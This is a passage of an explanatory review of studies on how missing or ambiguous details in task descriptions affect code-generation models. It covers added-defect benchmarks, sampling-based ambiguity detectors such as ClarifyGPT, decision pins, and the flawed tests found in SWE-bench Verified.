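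It isn't clear how many descriptions the models were tested on. The paper lists between 96 and 166 test items, depending on the condition, but a score of 45.99% doesn't correspond to a whole number of items out of 96. All thirty model scores in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 524, so each test set probably had 524 items. For these reasons, the rise from 30.34% to 38.96% is weak evidence that the models recovered missing details from the previous line. A better test would keep the training data and the final descriptions the same and change only the line before them.

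In the extended version, Improta and colleagues defend the unequal training sets. They argue that short sequences of dependent instructions are more common than long ones in real programs, and that every model had the same data within each condition. The shared data makes it fair to compare CodeBERT with CodeGen within a condition, but not to compare one condition with another.

They also tested three instruction-following models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, giving them the descriptions in a prompt without training them on the dataset. Training set size therefore couldn't affect their results when the prompt contained no worked examples. Relevant lines helped these models less than they helped the trained models, and irrelevant lines made their results much worse. This gives little support to the idea that models readily use context to fill gaps, although these models are small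 by current standards.

Even a relevant line may not contain the missing detail. One worked example in the longer prompts includes instructions to push "the pointer" onto the stack and then "move it to edi". The reference solution for the second step is `mov edi, esi`, but neither instruction mentions esi.

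## One Python task described in more and less detail

The assembly experiments removed words from complete descriptions, but an experiment can also start with very little detail and add more until the code is right. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,749 descriptions by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a function's name, its parameters and a few tests, and had to describe the function well enough for a language model to write it without seeing the tests.

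One task was a Python function, `total_bill(grocery_list, sales_tax)`. The table shows what the model still has to guess at three levels of detail.

| Description | Still open |
|---|---|
| Name and parameters only | How the list is laid out, whether the tax is a rate or an amount, whether to round |
| Multiply the second and third item of each inner list, add the results, multiply by the tax rate plus 1 | Whether to round |
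| The same, plus an instruction to shorten the result to two decimal places | Whether to round or cut off the extra digits |

In one test, the groceries cost 14.43 before a 7% tax, so the exact total is 15.4401, but the test expects 15.44. One student first wrote the second description in the table, and the model's code failed. The student then added the sentence about decimal places, and the new code passed every test. "Shorten" is still ambiguous, but rounding and cutting off both give 15.44 here. A model could have guessed two decimal places because bills usually have them, but that guess is unreliable because many programmers keep the exact figure and round only when they display it.

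For each task, the researchers listed the facts that a description should contain, such as the rounding. Descriptions that lacked one of these facts almost always failed. This result is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the facts partly by looking at successful descriptions. They also replaced technical terms with the students' own words, and vice versa. These swaps had fairly weak effects, and correcting a student's terminology rarely helped.

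### How PartialOrderEval varies the detail

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) use a method called PartialOrderEval to vary the detail in prompts systematically. Models that do well on general programming tasks do worse on specialised ones, and they wanted to know whether this is because the models lack knowledge of the field or because the prompts lack detail.

They used the 164 Python problems in HumanEval and 120 C++ problems from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific computing. Half of the ParEval problems ask for ordinary serial code. The other half ask for code that uses OpenMP, a standard way to divide work among processor cores that share memory. Each prompt consists of any necessary imports and helper functions, a description, and the function's signature (its name and parameters). Only the description changes:

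- **Least detail:** there is no description at all.
- **Most detail:** GPT-4.1 reads a correct solution and describes it step by step, without copying it word for word.
- **In between:** a smaller model summarises the full description in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200 words.

For comparison, the researchers also deleted paragraphs or blocks of sentences from the full description, regardless of content. This gave 41 prompts per problem.

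The order is partial because some pairs of prompts can't be ranked. If one prompt lacks the first fifth of the sentences and another lacks the last fifth, each contains something the other doesn't, so neither is more detailed. The summaries can be ranked by word limit, but a longer summary doesn't necessarily contain more information.

One C++ problem asks for an inverse Fourier transform, which turns a list of frequencies back into a signal. With no description, the model has the name `ifft` and the type of the input. The ten-word summary is "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform." The full description has four steps: flip the sign of the imaginary part of each number, apply the ordinary transform, flip the signs again, and divide by the length of the list. The 25-word summary already contains all four steps, and most of what the longer versions add is an explanation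 of why the steps work.

### How scores rose with detail

Zi and colleagues tested eight models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All are much less capable than current models. The table gives pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, with the summary's word limit in brackets.

| Description | HumanEval | ParEval, serial | ParEval, OpenMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's original | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
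| Summary | 92.1% (200) | 90.0% (150) | 80.0% (200) |
| Full | 86.0% | 98.3% | 96.7% |

On HumanEval, the model solved 28.0% of problems with no description, 79.9% with 50 words and 86.0% with 100. With the full description, it did no better than with the original and solved ten fewer problems than with the 200-word summary. Zi and colleagues suggest that too much text may distract a model.

On the OpenMP problems, the model solved 48.3% with no description, a far higher share than on HumanEval. Names such as `ifft` and `prefixSum` refer to standard algorithms, so the signature alone reveals much of what the function should do. The score then rose slowly as the prompts gained detail. The model solved 40 of the 60 problems with the original prompts and 58 with the full description.

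These gains depend on which details the description includes, not only on its length. When the researchers kept a random 80% of the paragraphs in the full HumanEval descriptions, the model scored 74.7%, well below its score with a 100-word summary. Random deletion may remove an important fact that a good summary would keep, and leave several sentences of explanation.

To find out which details helped, Zi and colleagues had a language model label the content of every summary. Nearly all summaries stated the goal of the task, and longer ones more often specified inputs and outputs, core behaviour, edge cases (unusual inputs such as an empty list) and the steps of the solution. Zi and colleagues call input and output specifications, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns the key drivers of the improvement, but the evidence is weak because everything else in the longer prompts also became more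 common as scores rose. Removing one kind of detail at a time would be a better test, which they leave to future work.

More specific instructions don't always help. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Making the prompt more specific improved Java code once the prompt included relevant examples, but results for Python changed much less.

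### How often benchmark descriptions were at fault

Some benchmark descriptions lack necessary details even before anyone alters them. In *Uncovering Weaknesses in Neural Code Generation*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 339 tasks from CoNaLa, a collection of how-to questions and short Python answers from programming forums. They compared each description with the reference solution and the code from three models, the strongest of which was GPT-4. For 26.84% of the tasks, they attributed all three models' failures to an inaccurate description. The description was incomplete in 16.52% of the tasks, vague in 6.49% and inconsistent in 6.19%, with some overlap.

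In one incomplete description, the user wants to turn parts of a table's index into columns but doesn't name them. The reference solution converts the parts called "tick" and "obs". One model converted the whole index, another looked for a part called "name", and GPT-4 converted only the first part. No model could have worked out the two names from the description.

The 26.84% reflects the descriptions more than the models. CoNaLa has no tests, so the study counted an output as a failure unless it matched the reference solution exactly, and almost none did. The annotators judged about 44% of GPT-4's outputs correct but different from the reference. CoNaLa's descriptions also average only about 10 words or symbols, compared with 68 in HumanEval+. The researchers found no inaccurate descriptions among the 115 HumanEval+ tasks they sampled.

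They then rewrote 90 of the faulty tasks, changing the description or, where it conflicted with the reference solution, the solution itself. GPT-4's exact matches rose from about 1% to 5%, while the other two models' didn't change. GPT-4's code also became more similar to the reference solutions, but without tests the study couldn't show how much more of it worked.

### Making good descriptions worse

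Larbi and colleagues took the opposite approach and added defects to the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP. They used GPT-4 to write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each. Five researchers reviewed every version, rated 85% as natural and found the intended defect in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand.

The seven models tested were GPT-4 and small and large versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5. The table gives their average pass@1.

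| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

The paper summarises the losses as 20 to 40 points, but contradictory descriptions lowered individual models' HumanEval scores by 33.5 to 77.5 points. A model could fail these tasks even if it understood the description. One contradictory version asks for the length of a string "in string format", while the tests still expect a number, so a model that followed the new instruction would fail.

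The incomplete versions vary widely in how much they leave out. One MBPP task is to find the n smallest items in a dataset, but its incomplete version specifies only "items from a dataset", which makes the original task impossible to recover. One HumanEval task is to turn lowercase letters into uppercase and the reverse. Its incomplete version omits the function's name, `flip_case`, and its example, but still describes the behaviour just as clearly. HumanEval's tests call functions by name, so some of the measured loss may come from missing names rather than missing details about behaviour.

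Most of the added failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results. On HumanEval, at least 95% of GPT-4's programs ran under every condition. The share that ran but failed a test rose from 24% with the original descriptions to 54% with incomplete ones, 65% with ambiguous ones and 89% with contradictory ones. As in the assembly experiments, the models still wrote valid code when they had less information about what it should do.

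Larbi and colleagues also sorted 3,114 error messages from the larger models' failed programs. They conclude that incomplete descriptions lead to structural errors, ambiguous ones to wrong assumptions about objects and their contents, and contradictory ones to confusion over names and values. The counts support the first conclusion best. Type errors, in which code applies an operation to the wrong kind of data, made up 83% of all messages, and incomplete descriptions produced the largest share of them (37%). The evidence for the other two conclusions is much weaker. The original descriptions produced more name and value errors than the contradictory ones, and only 18 messages were key errors, one of the two types the researchers link to ambiguity.

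The models were also poor at detecting the defects. When the researchers asked them to sort 600 descriptions into clear and unclear ones, the best score was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### When the rest of the prompt fills the gap

Four of the same researchers later tested whether these losses also occur with longer descriptions. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compared HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 problems from programming competitions. These problems usually include a full description, constraints, rules for input and output, and several worked examples.

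They changed each description in three separate ways and tested ten models. The score columns give the average change in pass@1, in percentage points. The last two columns give the average number of LiveCodeBench problems per model that changed from fail to pass and from pass to fail.

| Change | HumanEval score | LiveCodeBench score | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 | 29 | 39 |
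| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 | 41 | 43 |
| Typing and formatting errors | −1.5 | −0.4 | 30 | 34 |

The study confirms that missing text lowers scores on short descriptions, but finds almost no net loss on long ones. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of a list of "distinct positive integers" in which no two numbers add up to k. The altered version says only "integers", but a reader can still infer both missing words from an example in which the list has two numbers, k is 6 and the answer is 3, which is 1 + 2. If repeats were allowed, 1 + 1 would give a smaller sum, and so would 0 + 1 if zero were allowed.

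Redundancy may not be the only reason for the difference, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how much of them the models may have seen in training. Weak models solve few LiveCodeBench problems even with complete descriptions, so their scores can't fall far. GPT-5-mini did best on both benchmarks. When a requirement was missing, its score fell 4.0 points from 52.5% on LiveCodeBench and 9.7 points from 96.3% on HumanEval. It therefore lost 8% and 10% of its original scores, so the longer descriptions did little to make up for the missing requirement for this model. Removing the examples as well as the requirement would show how much the examples help.

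Function and parameter names also affect scores. For HumanEval, the researchers separated the effect of vaguer wording from the effect of vaguer names. On average, rewording the description lowered scores by 3.9 points, and renaming functions and parameters lowered them by another 3.2. The split varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing from the rewording but 7.3 points from the renaming, while StarCoder2-15B lost 11.0 points from the rewording and almost nothing more from the renaming. A name such as `intersperse` indicates what the function does, but it may also help the model recall a solution from its training data, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

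Akli and colleagues also argue that leaving text out of a task description can improve the code. In one problem, a traveller must visit every city in a road network. The roads total 9 in length, and the longest route without backtracking has length 7, so the shortest trip is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. Given the full description, a model subtracted the longest single road, of length 4, and got 14. After the researchers removed an upper limit on road lengths from the description, the model used the right formula. They suggest that the limit had led it towards a memorised shortcut.

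This may be true of some problems, but there is little evidence that it is true in general. Adding typing errors, which were meant to leave the meaning intact, fixed about as many problems as removing a requirement did. The counts for typing errors come from subtracting the other two rows from the paper's totals. Almost any change to a prompt seems to fix some problems and break others.

The paper also points to problems that improved in at least two models, 69 after vaguer wording and 27 after a requirement was removed. If each model's improvements had fallen on problems at random, the expected counts would be about 58 and 31. Akli and colleagues describe their explanations as hypotheses that still need controlled experiments.

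### What a rising curve can show

When a model's score rises with added detail, the model was able to write the code once it had the extra text, as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was for the OpenMP problems. The higher score doesn't show what the model lacked before, because the added text may have supplied missing intent or revealed the solution.

The sentence about decimal places in `total_bill` specifies what the function must return. The steps for the inverse Fourier transform mostly explain how to compute a result that the original prompt had already made clear. In that prompt's example, the input is four ones followed by four zeros, and the first output is 0.5. The inputs add up to 4, so a reader can work out that the function divides by the length of the list, 8. A model that failed on the original prompt but passed with the four steps probably didn't know the method or didn't think of it.

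A description can reveal more of the solution while stating less of the intent. For one OpenMP problem, the original prompt asks for a prefix sum (a list of running totals) and includes an example that turns 1, 7, 4 into 1, 8, 12. The 25-word summary explains how to split the list into chunks, add up each chunk and combine the results, but it leaves out the example. Without the example, the reader can't tell whether the first total should be 1 or 0, and both conventions are common. Ranked by word limit, this summary still counts as more detailed than a ten-word one that might have stated the convention.

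The rise on OpenMP can't settle the question that Zi and colleagues began with, because the full descriptions came from the solutions and so contain the specialist knowledge that the models may have lacked. The highest scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B are also partly due to the study's design. The researchers used this model to check the full descriptions, and they edited or regenerated 19 of the 60 OpenMP ones to reach a pass@1 of at least 80%. They report similar trends for the Llama models, which weren't used in that check, so the rise is more believable than how high the scores peaked.

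A flat curve is just as hard to interpret. On HumanEval, full descriptions did no better than the originals. The originals may already contain enough detail, or the model may remember some of the solutions. Akli and colleagues cite estimates that 8% to 18% of the benchmark overlaps with training data. Low scores on the least detailed descriptions don't show whether the model guessed the missing details as well as possible. To measure the effect of missing intent, an experiment would have to add one fact about the required behaviour at a time, without adding any guidance on how to achieve it.

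## When repeated attempts agree on the wrong reading

Benchmarks include known answers to check code against, but someone who has just written a description has none, so a tool needs some other sign to warn them that a detail is missing. Researchers often use disagreement. They assume that if a description allows several readings, a model that answers it many times will write programs that behave differently. When Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption, they found many tasks on which all the programs behaved identically and were wrong.

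### How ClarifyGPT decides when to ask

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, use disagreement to decide when a tool should put a clarifying question to the user. One of their examples is an MBPP task to sort a list, which leaves open whether the order is ascending or descending. On its own, ChatGPT chose descending order and failed the tests. ClarifyGPT handles such a task in four steps:

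1. A language model writes some test inputs for the description, including unusual ones.
2. ClarifyGPT derives many more inputs from these by making small changes that suit the type of data, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
3. The model writes several programs for the same description, with enough randomness for them to differ.
4. ClarifyGPT runs every program on every input and compares the outputs.

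If all the outputs match, the tool treats the description as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by behaviour and shows the model one from each group, and the model writes a question about the difference. For the list 3, 1, 2, some programs might return 1, 2, 3 and others 3, 2, 1, so the question would be which order the user wants.

The check flagged 140 of the 427 tasks in a hand-verified version of MBPP. A bug in one program can trigger a needless question about a clear description. If every program fills a gap the same way, the check misses it, and the user receives code without learning that there was a choice.

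### How often ten programs agreed and failed

Richter and Papadakis measure incoherence as the chance that two of a model's programs for the same description, picked at random, give different outputs on a random test input. Semantic collapse occurs when repeated sampling yields only one behaviour although the description allows more than one. The collapse is benign if that behaviour is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't. The samples look equally consistent in both cases, so nobody can tell which kind of collapse has occurred without knowing the intent. In their experiments, a task counted as a detrimental collapse if all the sampled programs gave the same outputs on the benchmark's test inputs and none of them passed.

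The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all since superseded. Each usually wrote ten programs per task. The tasks came from MBPP+, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, both in their original form and with the defects that Larbi, Akli and their colleagues added.

On average, the common assumption held. The added defects made Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs 2.79 times as incoherent. But on many tasks, nothing varied. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, and its last column is the fourth divided by the third.

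| Altered descriptions | Agreed and failed before the change | All ten agreed | All ten agreed and failed | Agreements that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+, ambiguous | 11.1% | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP+, incomplete | 11.1% | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
| MBPP+, contradictory | 11.1% | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval+ | 3.0% | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.4% | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

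When a model wrote ten matching programs from an incomplete MBPP+ description, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Agreement was a much better sign of correctness on HumanEval+, where the altered descriptions still include worked examples that can supply a missing requirement.

Some of these failures aren't caused by a wrong reading. On LiveCodeBench, the added defects made almost no difference, so most failures there probably have another cause, such as a mistake that the model repeats on a hard problem. The results for contradictory descriptions overstate the problem because a model that follows the new instruction fails the original tests. The MBPP+ rows for ambiguous and incomplete descriptions are the best evidence that models settle on one unintended reading.

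The Qwen3 results add less support than they seem to. The model's published pass rates on the incomplete MBPP+ tasks are identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes, which looks like a copying error.

Sampling more programs reduces the share of tasks on which they all agree and fail, but slowly. On the original MBPP+ tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 19.6% with five samples to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, also reduced the share a little. On nearly half of the ambiguous tasks, none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 25 programs passed, so a user who read them all would not have found the intended behaviour.

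### What agreement hides from a detector

Suppose 70% of the people who ask for a sorted list want ascending order and 30% want descending order. A model writes ten programs, and nine of them sort in ascending order. That 90% measures how often the model produces ascending sorts, not how likely a user is to want one. A tool that returns the majority program satisfies 70% of users. ClarifyGPT does better here because one differing program is enough for it to ask the user a question.

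But the model will not always produce that program. If it sorts in ascending order 90% of the time, all ten programs agree in 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of runs. In those runs ClarifyGPT asks nothing, and 30% of users get the wrong order. The table shows how this changes with how often the model sorts in ascending order, assuming that users answer every question correctly.

| Programs that sort in ascending order | Chance that all ten agree | Users who get the order they want |
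|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 73% |

The detector works best when the model's programs vary as much as its users' intentions do. If nearly all the programs follow the same reading, the detector is hardly better than the best guess.

Richter and Papadakis also calculate that if k sampled programs all agree, the chance that the next one behaves differently is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k), with 95% confidence. For ten samples this limit is 26%, so they could easily miss a fairly common alternative. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which would have cost $391 for the 378 MBPP+ tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one sample each. Even then, the limit applies only to what the model would write next and doesn't show that the programs are right.

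To see how this affects a detector in use, the researchers simulated ClarifyGPT's dialogue, with a second model playing a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP+ tasks, asking questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. For 23.0% of the tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions were about the wrong detail, because two wrong programs may differ only on an edge case.

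The study also reports that detrimental collapse rose from 23.0% to 48.7% during these dialogues. A dialogue ends only when all the programs agree, so every remaining failure then counts as a detrimental collapse, and 48.7% is the share left after the 51.3% that passed. The increase therefore doesn't mean that the questions did harm.

Tools that use agreement to choose among programs or to estimate whether code is correct have the same weakness. They assign their highest confidence to a wrong program when the model writes it every time.

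### Why a model might settle on one reading

Richter and Papadakis leave the causes of collapse to later work. Memorised benchmark solutions can't fully explain it, because the models also agreed on wrong programs for LiveCodeBench problems published after their training data ended. Other researchers have studied how training narrows a model's output, but mostly in chat and mathematics.

The form of the training data may be one reason repeated attempts agree on the wrong reading. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes how developers turn a general code model into an assistant by training it on instruction-response pairs. In one method, OSS-Instruct, a model reads existing code and writes an instruction for it. The pair presents that code as the answer, even though the code settles details the instruction leaves out. A model might well learn from such pairs to fill gaps without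 comment. This is conjecture, and testing it would require comparing models trained on one program per description with models trained on several.

Likelihood training, which makes a model's output resemble its training examples, explains less of the agreement between attempts than it first appears to. If 70% of the programs for a description sort in ascending order, the model that fits the data best also sorts in ascending order 70% of the time. The settings used to draw answers from the model then make the common reading more frequent. At temperature 0.8, which Richter and Papadakis used, 70% becomes about 74% if the choice depends on a single word, and at temperature 0 it becomes 100%. A larger effect would have to come from training data that is narrower than what users want.

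Some evidence suggests that narrow data has this effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through the stages of its later training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, on 15 sets of tasks that included HumanEval and MBPP. One version learned from the answers of only two other models and lost 62% of its variety in the first stage. A version with broader data lost 38% in that stage and another 23 percentage points in preference training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the second version started from the first.

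On code, a drop in failing programs accounted for over 90% of the lost variety on HumanEval and 62% on MBPP. But the study counts a program as wrong if it fails the benchmark's tests. If a task leaves the sort order unstated and the tests expect ascending order, a model that stops writing programs that sort in descending order makes fewer errors by this measure, but it has also lost a reasonable reading of the task.

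Preference training can narrow output much further, at least in theory, even though it usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that when raters choose between two answers, the ideal result of this training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · p^(1/β),

where π(y) is the probability of answer y after training, π₀(y) is its probability before, p is the share of raters who prefer it, and β is the strength of the penalty, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. If the model starts out even, 70% of raters prefer ascending order and β is 0.1, the odds become 0.7¹⁰ to 0.3¹⁰. The model then sorts in ascending order 99.98% of the time, and ten samples almost never disagree.

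Real training usually stops short of the ideal, and raters may never compare the two readings side by side. Slocum and colleagues tested their ideas on chat, multiple-choice questions and mathematics, so the link to unstated details in code is an inference. Raters may also favour answers the model was already likely to give, even among equally correct ones, according to evidence cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026).

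Some studies find more variety. The same paper shows that some models vary more than the data they should match. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), later training increased the number of distinct valid programs because more of the programs were valid. Among the valid programs, however, preference training led to more duplicates.

Rewarding models for passing tests may also make repeated attempts agree. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to push a model towards one outcome, even when several are valid. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts something similar for pass-or-fail rewards when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. The effect measured in Olmo 3 was modest. On code tasks, a version trained only with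 rewards for passing tests kept 90% of the original model's variety, while one trained with general rewards kept all of it.

Tests can also favour one reading directly. For part of its training, the model in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) earned rewards for passing automatically written tests. Its developers kept the tests on which independently written solutions agreed most. If a task doesn't state a sort order and nine of ten solutions sort in ascending order, the test they keep will probably expect ascending order, and training will then discourage descending order. Nobody has shown that the procedure has this effect.

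There is direct evidence, though from mathematics, that rewarding only correct answers teaches models not to admit that information is missing. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, removed necessary facts from competition problems. In one problem, the task is to find which number someone erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1. Without the words about starting with 1, the problem has no single answer, but a trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

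All four models in the study could answer "I don't know". After ordinary training, they did so on at most 2% of a test set of unanswerable problems. When the researchers made a tenth of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the models for answering "I don't know" to those, three of the models gave that answer on 73% to 90% of the test set. The fourth and smallest model hardly changed. For those three models, at least, the reward had a large influence on whether they filled a gap or pointed it out.

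None of these studies counted how many different readings of an underspecified coding task a model still produced after each stage of training. That count would show at which stage the range of readings begins to collapse.

### Recording the choice as a test

A tool can deliberately create disagreement between programs instead of waiting for it. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) proposes that a model first list the points a description leaves open. For each point, the model writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there and looks for an input on which they give different results. A person picks the result they want, and the tool stores the point, the input and the chosen result as a "decision pin".

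A request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere can leave open how to handle a negative radius. Given a radius of −2, one program stops with an error and the other returns −33.51, so this input reveals the choice. A radius of 3.5 gives the same volume either way, so it would be useless as a pin. ClarifyGPT also finds revealing inputs, but only when its samples happen to differ, and it discards those inputs after asking its question. A pin remains available as a test for later code.

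To test the idea, Mitsui built 40 short Python tasks, each with one unspecified detail and two reference solutions that handle it differently. Both solutions are defensible, so neither is wrong until someone specifies the detail. This avoids a weakness of the collapse experiments, whose hidden tests accepted only one reading.

Ordinary tests often missed the open point. Three models wrote 600 test suites for these tasks, and 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could tell the two solutions apart. Pins did much better, with Claude Sonnet 5 producing a usable pin for the intended point in 34 of the 40 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 36. Writing the two throwaway programs helped one model find a revealing input for six more tasks, but helped the other with only one more.

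The pins also worked well as tests, agreeing with the benchmark's own check on 96% to 97% of 703 newly written programs. All 24 disagreements came from three tasks. In one, programs crashed by accident on a negative number, and the pin counted the crash as a deliberate error.

A pin's recorded input and result can also go into the prompt as an instruction. In all 210 attempts, the new code gave the recorded result on that input, as expected, since the prompt contained the answer. On other inputs, pins did no better than a written rule that stated exactly which cases it covered. The advantage of a pin is that it can also be used to check the code.

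In one case, a written rule required a function to accept decimal numbers, so an input of 3.5 should have returned 29.75. When the prompt also included a general rule that invalid input must cause an error, both models treated 3.5 as invalid. Each model was asked five times to find a conflict between the rules and never found one, but running the function on the recorded input exposed the conflict immediately.

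Mitsui did not measure how much work pins would create for people. Only 37% to 40% of the points that passed the two-program check concerned the choice built into the task, so a user might have to make several other decisions before reaching that one. The tasks are also small and independent. A model drafted their open points, so the tasks may leave out gaps that models tend not to notice.

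## Tests that require names the task never states

A decision pin records a choice someone made knowingly. Tests in real software projects also record choices, but developers often write them alongside the code they check, so a test may depend on a function name or warning text that nobody had thought of when a user first reported the problem. This does little harm inside the project, but it matters when a benchmark gives a model the original report and grades the model's code with the later tests.

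### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the best-known benchmark of this kind from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues, and developers propose changes to the code in pull requests. The researchers collected about 93,000 pull requests and made tasks from them in three steps:

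1. They kept the pull requests that a project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. This left 11,407.
2. They separated the new tests from the rest of the change, which became the reference solution.
3. They ran the tests on the old code with and without the reference solution, and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it.

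This left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it was before the change. It doesn't see the tests or the discussion in the pull request, where developers often settle the details. Its code must pass the tests that failed before the reference solution was applied and passed afterward, along with older tests that check whether anything else has broken.

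Jimenez and colleagues wrote that the name of a new function is usually arbitrary, and that even human developers might find it impossible to pass a test that calls such a function. They therefore discarded tasks whose tests raised import or attribute errors, Python's errors for names that don't exist, when run on the old code. This check can't catch every unstated detail, because a call with an unknown parameter raises a type error and a warning with the wrong wording only fails its test.

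### Screening for the Verified subset

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove the unfair tasks by hand. In one of them, a user of the machine learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` parameter and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" A programmer could reasonably make the parameter work, but the hidden test requires a warning that the parameter is unused and will be removed, in the exact words the developers agreed on in the pull request.

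OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, with three developers rating each task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if even one developer considered either fault severe. It dropped 68.3% of the tasks in total, including some for other problems, and took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

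GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new subset. The subset contains more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible ones. The strict screening rule probably discarded some sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges, but it still let many flawed ones through.

### The audit of 138 difficult tasks

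OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Main flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
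|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check functionality missing from the description | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

These rates don't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that models failed, and tests that require arbitrary names cause failures. If the reviewers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The 362 tasks outside the sample may include similar flaws that o3 got past by guessing or remembering the expected detail.

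### A function, two issues and a parameter

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a program. In the issue, a user points out that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type, and asks for the types to appear in the diagram. The developer's solution includes a new helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. If the function is missing, Python can't load the test file, so none of its tests run, even if the diagram shows the types correctly.

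A model might choose the same name by luck, but it would also have to put the function in the right file. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the user never chose the name. A test that ran pyreverse on the user's example and checked the diagram would have accepted any name. The failure is an import error, which the original filter was supposed to catch, and it isn't clear how this task passed it.

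The task description for sympy-18199 leaves out a whole set of features. `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy, finds numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when p divides a. For example, if a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17, then a and 0⁵ both leave no remainder when divided by p, so 0 should be among the answers.

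The pull request fixed this issue and two others, and also made the function work when p is not prime. Its tests cover all three issues, which were described publicly, but the description given to the models contains only the one about 0. OpenAI reports that models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The third task, django-14725, is harder to classify. Django is a framework for building websites, and one of its features, the model formset, displays several database records as forms on one page. In the original ticket, *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, Graham points out that there is no reliable way to make an "edit only" page, where visitors can change records but not add any. The hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`.

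The ticket hints at the name `edit_only`, which the tests require, but doesn't ask for it. Rav (2016), in *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation*, instead proposed a parameter called `can_create`, which follows the convention of Django's existing `can_delete` and `can_order`. That version would have failed the tests even if it worked perfectly. A student project, parthvpatil (2019), in *GSoC Task 6*, used `edit_only`.

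In its reasoning on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". The parameter did arrive in version 4.1, but Paroz reported in *New FormSet.edit_only only set when formset created by modelformset_factory* that saving crashed if a programmer had created the formset without `modelformset_factory`. A solution that avoided this crash could still have scored zero if it gave the parameter a different name.

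### When the missing detail comes from memory

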